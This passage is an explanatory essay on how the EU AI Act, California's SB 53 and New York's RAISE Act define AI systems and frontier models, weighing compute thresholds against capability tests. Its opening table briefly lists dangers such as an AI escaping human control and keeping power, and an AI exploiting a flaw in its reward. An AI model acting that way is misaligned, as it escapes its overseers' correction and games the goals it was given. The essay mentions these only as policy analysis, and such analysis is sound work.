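People also give systems power voluntarily. An agent that can't open files or send messages isn't much use, so its owner has a reason to grant it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hold back when a system is hard to control, because its mistakes would cost them money. That seems likely for mistakes that appear quickly and harm the company itself, but less likely for failures that are rare or mostly harm other people.

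### Sorting the arguments by what they need

Each argument about danger relies on different properties of the AI system. "Goal pursuit" below means that the system itself keeps steering towards some outcome.

| Argument | Needs broad ability? | Needs goal pursuit? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes human control and keeps its power | Yes, in most versions | Yes |
| An AI exploits a flaw in its reward | No | Yes, though the goal can be as simple as a game score |
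| A general assistant helps a criminal with many kinds of task | Yes | No, since the criminal supplies the goal |
| Someone misuses a specialised biological design model | No | No |
| An unreliable system fails while running something important | No | No |
| People gradually hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back | No, though it makes this more tempting | No |

Broad ability can still make the other dangers worse. For instance, a general assistant might explain a specialised biological model to someone who could not have used it alone.

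## How do laws decide which systems count?

A company needs to know whether a law covers its software before selling it, whereas researchers can leave a borderline case open for decades. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a wide category, the "AI system", which includes many narrow programs, and a more restrictive one, the "general-purpose AI model", which must be able to do many kinds of task. California and New York regulate a much smaller group, general models trained with an enormous amount of computing power.

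### The seven parts of an "AI system"

The EU's definition of an AI system closely follows one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2023. The main difference is that the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary, while the EU puts them in the definition itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which appeared in February 2025 and became final that July, divide the definition into seven elements:

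- The system is machine-based. This includes quantum computers, and even biological material if it does computation.
- It has some autonomy. Software that turns typed-in data into a recommendation has enough, because nobody specified the exact output.
- It may adapt after deployment. The word "may" makes this optional.
- It has objectives. Programmers can state them in the code, or an observer can deduce them from the system's behaviour.
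- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Its outputs are such things as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

The Act makes adaptation optional, so it does not require what Wang considers the essence of intelligence. A system can also have an element of the definition during development and lose it later, so a language model that stopped learning when its training ended still qualifies.

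Most of these elements exclude very little, so the definition's scope depends largely on the word "infers". According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A system can qualify by using machine learning or by reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded.

### Software that the guidelines leave out

The Commission lists four groups of software that can fall outside the definition even if they infer things in a limited way:

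- Aids to mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a simulation of the atmosphere.
- Basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of last month's sales.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

Some of the reasons for these exclusions have little basis in the definition. The atmospheric model uses machine learning, which the Act counts as an AI technique, but the Commission excludes the model because it doesn't go beyond "basic data processing". The Commission suggests that long-established use may be a sign of this, which comes close to adopting Hofstadter's joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance, which the definition doesn't mention either.

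The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a chatbot

The guidelines don't mention thermostats, but how the definition applies to them is fairly clear. An old thermostat with a metal strip that bends as it warms does no computing, so it fails the first element. A digital thermostat meets six of the seven elements. It runs on a chip, works without supervision, has an objective, and makes decisions that change a room's temperature. It fails only because a person wrote its rule, "if it is too cold, start heating". A thermostat that used machine learning to predict when people would come home could be an AI system, unless its method was as simple as taking an average.

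Deep Blue is harder to classify. The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that looks ahead using minimax, which assumes each side will make its best move, and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Deep Blue fits that description well, but the same guidelines list search among the techniques that can make something an AI system. They also say that heuristic methods may lack adaptability, although the Act doesn't require adaptability. Medical expert systems are hard to classify too, because the guidelines give early diagnostic programs as a prominent example of AI and later refer to some "non-AI medical device expert systems".

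AlphaZero would count much more easily, because it learned chess by playing against itself. On this reading, the law can cover one program and exclude another that does the same job, because they were built differently. Block would probably approve of looking at what produces the moves, though his question was about intelligence, unlike the Commission's.

A chatbot built on a language model clearly counts, because the model learned from data and the chatbot produces content that affects its users. The guidelines mention language models that learn by predicting the next piece of text.

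### What a wide definition costs

A wide definition makes companies check a lot of simple software. The Commission says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, so a firm with 200 programs may need 200 assessments. The extra work is limited, though, because the Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A company whose chess program counted as an AI system would normally have nothing further to do.

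A narrow definition can also create loopholes. The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but only if it is an AI system. The Commission mentions logistic regression, a standard statistical method that some banks use for this purpose, in its exclusions, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers credit scoring. If it does, a bank could avoid the rules by using this older method, and rejected applicants would be no better off. When the duties already depend on how a system is used, it seems better to err on the side of a wide definition.

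### General-purpose models

The Act's second category is much closer to a restrictive definition of intelligence. A model counts as general-purpose AI if it shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The model's provider must meet documentation and transparency requirements even if nobody uses it for anything on the Act's high-risk list.

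"Significant generality" is vague, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) use training compute, which is easier to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an earlier draft proposed 10<sup>22</sup> operations as a proxy for generality and capability.

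A common rule of thumb shows how large a model this means:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 3 billion parameters that trains on 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6 × 3 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just over the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines' own reference models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. These models are small by current standards, so the threshold is meant to cover most serious language models, not just the best.

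However, the Commission treats compute only as evidence of generality, which is the real criterion. Its guidelines give examples of models that used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations but are not general-purpose. One is a model trained only to transcribe speech, which produces text like a chatbot but can't summarise the meeting it has just transcribed. Others are models trained only to play chess or video games, or only to model the weather.

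CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that general-purpose models above a higher threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, may count as presenting systemic risk, which brings further obligations. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Frontier models in California and New York

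California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, combines generality, compute and the size of the developer. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) begins with a definition of an AI model that resembles the OECD's and then narrows it:

1. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
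2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).
3. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes its developer's control or gives expert help with a biological weapon. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but recognised that their models might later become dangerous and require new legislation.

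New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version defines foundation models, frontier models and large frontier developers almost exactly as California does, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

The amendment removed a useful provision from the 2025 text. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output to have similar capabilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10<sup>25</sup>. Under the new text, the small model probably doesn't count as a frontier model, even if it is nearly as capable.

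| | EU "AI system" | EU "general-purpose AI model" | California and New York "frontier model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital thermostat with a fixed rule | No | No | No |
| Deep Blue | Probably not | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No | No |
| Model that only designs proteins | Yes, once built into a system | Probably not | Probably not, whatever its compute |
| Language model, 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Yes, once built into a system | Yes | No |
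| Language model, 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, once built into a system | Yes, with possible systemic risk | Yes |

### Does compute still identify the most capable models?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took considerably less (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). They included some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the totals include reinforcement learning, so they are comparable with California's threshold. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

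This is a serious problem for the state laws. They cover Anthropic if even one of its models exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but most of the duties apply model by model. A leading model that took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need no transparency report, and California encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving such models. A rich company that never crossed the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer.

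The EU's thresholds would still cover the same model, since its training compute would be five times the threshold for systemic risk and 500 times the one for generality. Kaplan's statement shows that 10<sup>26</sup> is a poor test of which models are the most capable, but it doesn't show that 10<sup>23</sup> is a poor test of generality. Improvements in training methods could eventually make that test unreliable too. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>23</sup> in ten years.

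Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers. The lower threshold would be an easy improvement, although it would also need revising.

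Other measurements of training have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for four OpenAI models:

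| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan prefers combining several measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

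Testing finished models is more direct than using a compute threshold, but a developer can't know the result before training starts. California's law requires officials to recommend each year whether to update its definitions, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. They must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute lets developers tell in advance, and outsiders can check it fairly well if companies disclose it. A sensible compromise is to keep a lower compute threshold as a first filter and use capability tests to decide which models need the strictest rules. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California proposed safety standards and continuing oversight of developers in November 2026.

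### Specialised models that slip through

Lowering the computing-power threshold in California's law would not bring in a specialised biological model, because a model that only designs proteins is not "designed for generality of output". Such a model might still help someone make a weapon, which is one of the dangers the law names.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate threshold for each dangerous subject would let legislators regulate narrow models without regulating every speech transcriber, but it only works for dangers they have anticipated.

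### Do these definitions settle the scientific question?

In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duty. This gave botanists no reason to stop classing them as fruit, because the court was deciding how traders and cooks used the word "vegetable". Similarly, the AI Act leaves out *E. coli* because companies do not sell bacteria as software. This omission is no evidence about whether bacteria are cognitive, and none of these laws defines intelligence.

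Legal and scientific definitions are, in Carnap's terms, explications for different purposes, so a good legal definition also needs qualities that a scientific one can do without. A regulator couldn't use Chollet's measure of learning efficiency, because nobody can calculate it. A revenue of $500 million is easy to verify, though it has nothing to do with how a model works.

Researchers can still use the legal cases to test the wording of their own definitions. The OECD, the EU and two American states seemed to find "infers" clear enough to adopt, but the Commission struggled to say whether a chess program infers. A scientist who defines intelligence as the ability to infer will have the same trouble deciding whether Deep Blue is intelligent.
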